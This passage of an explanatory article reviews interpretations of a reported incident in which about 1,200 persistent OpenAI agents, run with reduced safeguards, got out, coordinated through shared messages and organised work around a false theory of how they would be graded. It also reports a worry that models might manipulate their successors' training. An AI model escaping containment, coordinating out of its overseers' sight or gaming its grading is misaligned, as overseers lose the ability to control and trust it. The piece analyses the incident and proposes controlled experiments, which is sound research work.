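Dwarkesh Patel defends calling these agents a civilization because they formed hierarchies and rules for working together, called themselves a "collective", and in some cases gave up their own chances of success to help others. Later agents also built on work that earlier ones had left behind. When readers accused him of anthropomorphism, he replied that the behaviour makes no sense without concepts such as motivation and collaboration, and that he would use the same word for an alien species that behaved this way. His main worry is that smarter models might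 manipulate the training of their successors, whatever people call the agents.

Rao discusses criticism from the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who sees a failure of ordinary computer security. In her view, OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly protected environment and didn't watch them closely enough. She argues that an attacker's ability can only be judged relative to the defences and, like other critics, objects to the word "rogue". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, like Olson, objects to Patel's claims about what the agents felt.

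Rao takes a position between Patel and Khlaaf, in an essay he labels as AI-assisted. He thinks bad security explains how the agents got out but not how they organised themselves. He compares the agents to ants, which lay trails using ordinary chemicals, though the chemistry alone doesn't explain the trail. He finds clear evidence that the agents planned and some evidence that they organised themselves, but none that they invented their own ultimate goal. He criticises Patel for starting from a real similarity, such as information passing from earlier agents to later ones, and then adding loyalty, excitement and political leadership, which the similarity doesn't establish.

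Rao's best evidence that the messages mattered is that the agents came to share a false theory about how OpenAI would grade them, and hundreds of them organised work around it. Because the theory was false, the actual grading can't explain that work. Explaining it requires knowing what the agents wrote and which other agents read it.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was too much for people to examine in time. They warned that these agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying. This affects every interpretation of the evidence, since it may have made the group look more impressive or better coordinated than it was.

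Rao proposes fixing the security, giving a large group of agents a safe shared message board and hard separate tasks, and seeing whether the organisation returns. He also suggests removing the board's social vocabulary while keeping its facts, or keeping shared memory while preventing direct messages. Results like these would help decide between the three readings:

| Reading | Results that would favour it |
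|---|---|
| Civilization | New agents adopt their predecessors' roles and rules, keep them on unrelated tasks, and follow them even when doing so lowers their own scores |
| Ordinary security failure | With sound security, agents share a few useful facts but form no lasting roles, and equally many agents without a message board achieve as much |
| Rao's | Organisation returns in a secure environment, and changing a shared belief on the board changes how the group divides its work, but the roles don't persist without that shared record |

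The comparison with agents that can't communicate is essential because 1,200 agents have far more computation than one. Kim and colleagues controlled for this in their small teams, but comparing the July group with a single agent doesn't control for it. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with a model that hasn't been trained to collaborate. Patel reports that OpenAI was training its model to work with other agents, so if only that model's groups organised themselves, the training would explain much of the result. Researchers could also measure how a single agent responds to messages from others, as in the naming game, and check whether those responses predict what 1,200 agents do.
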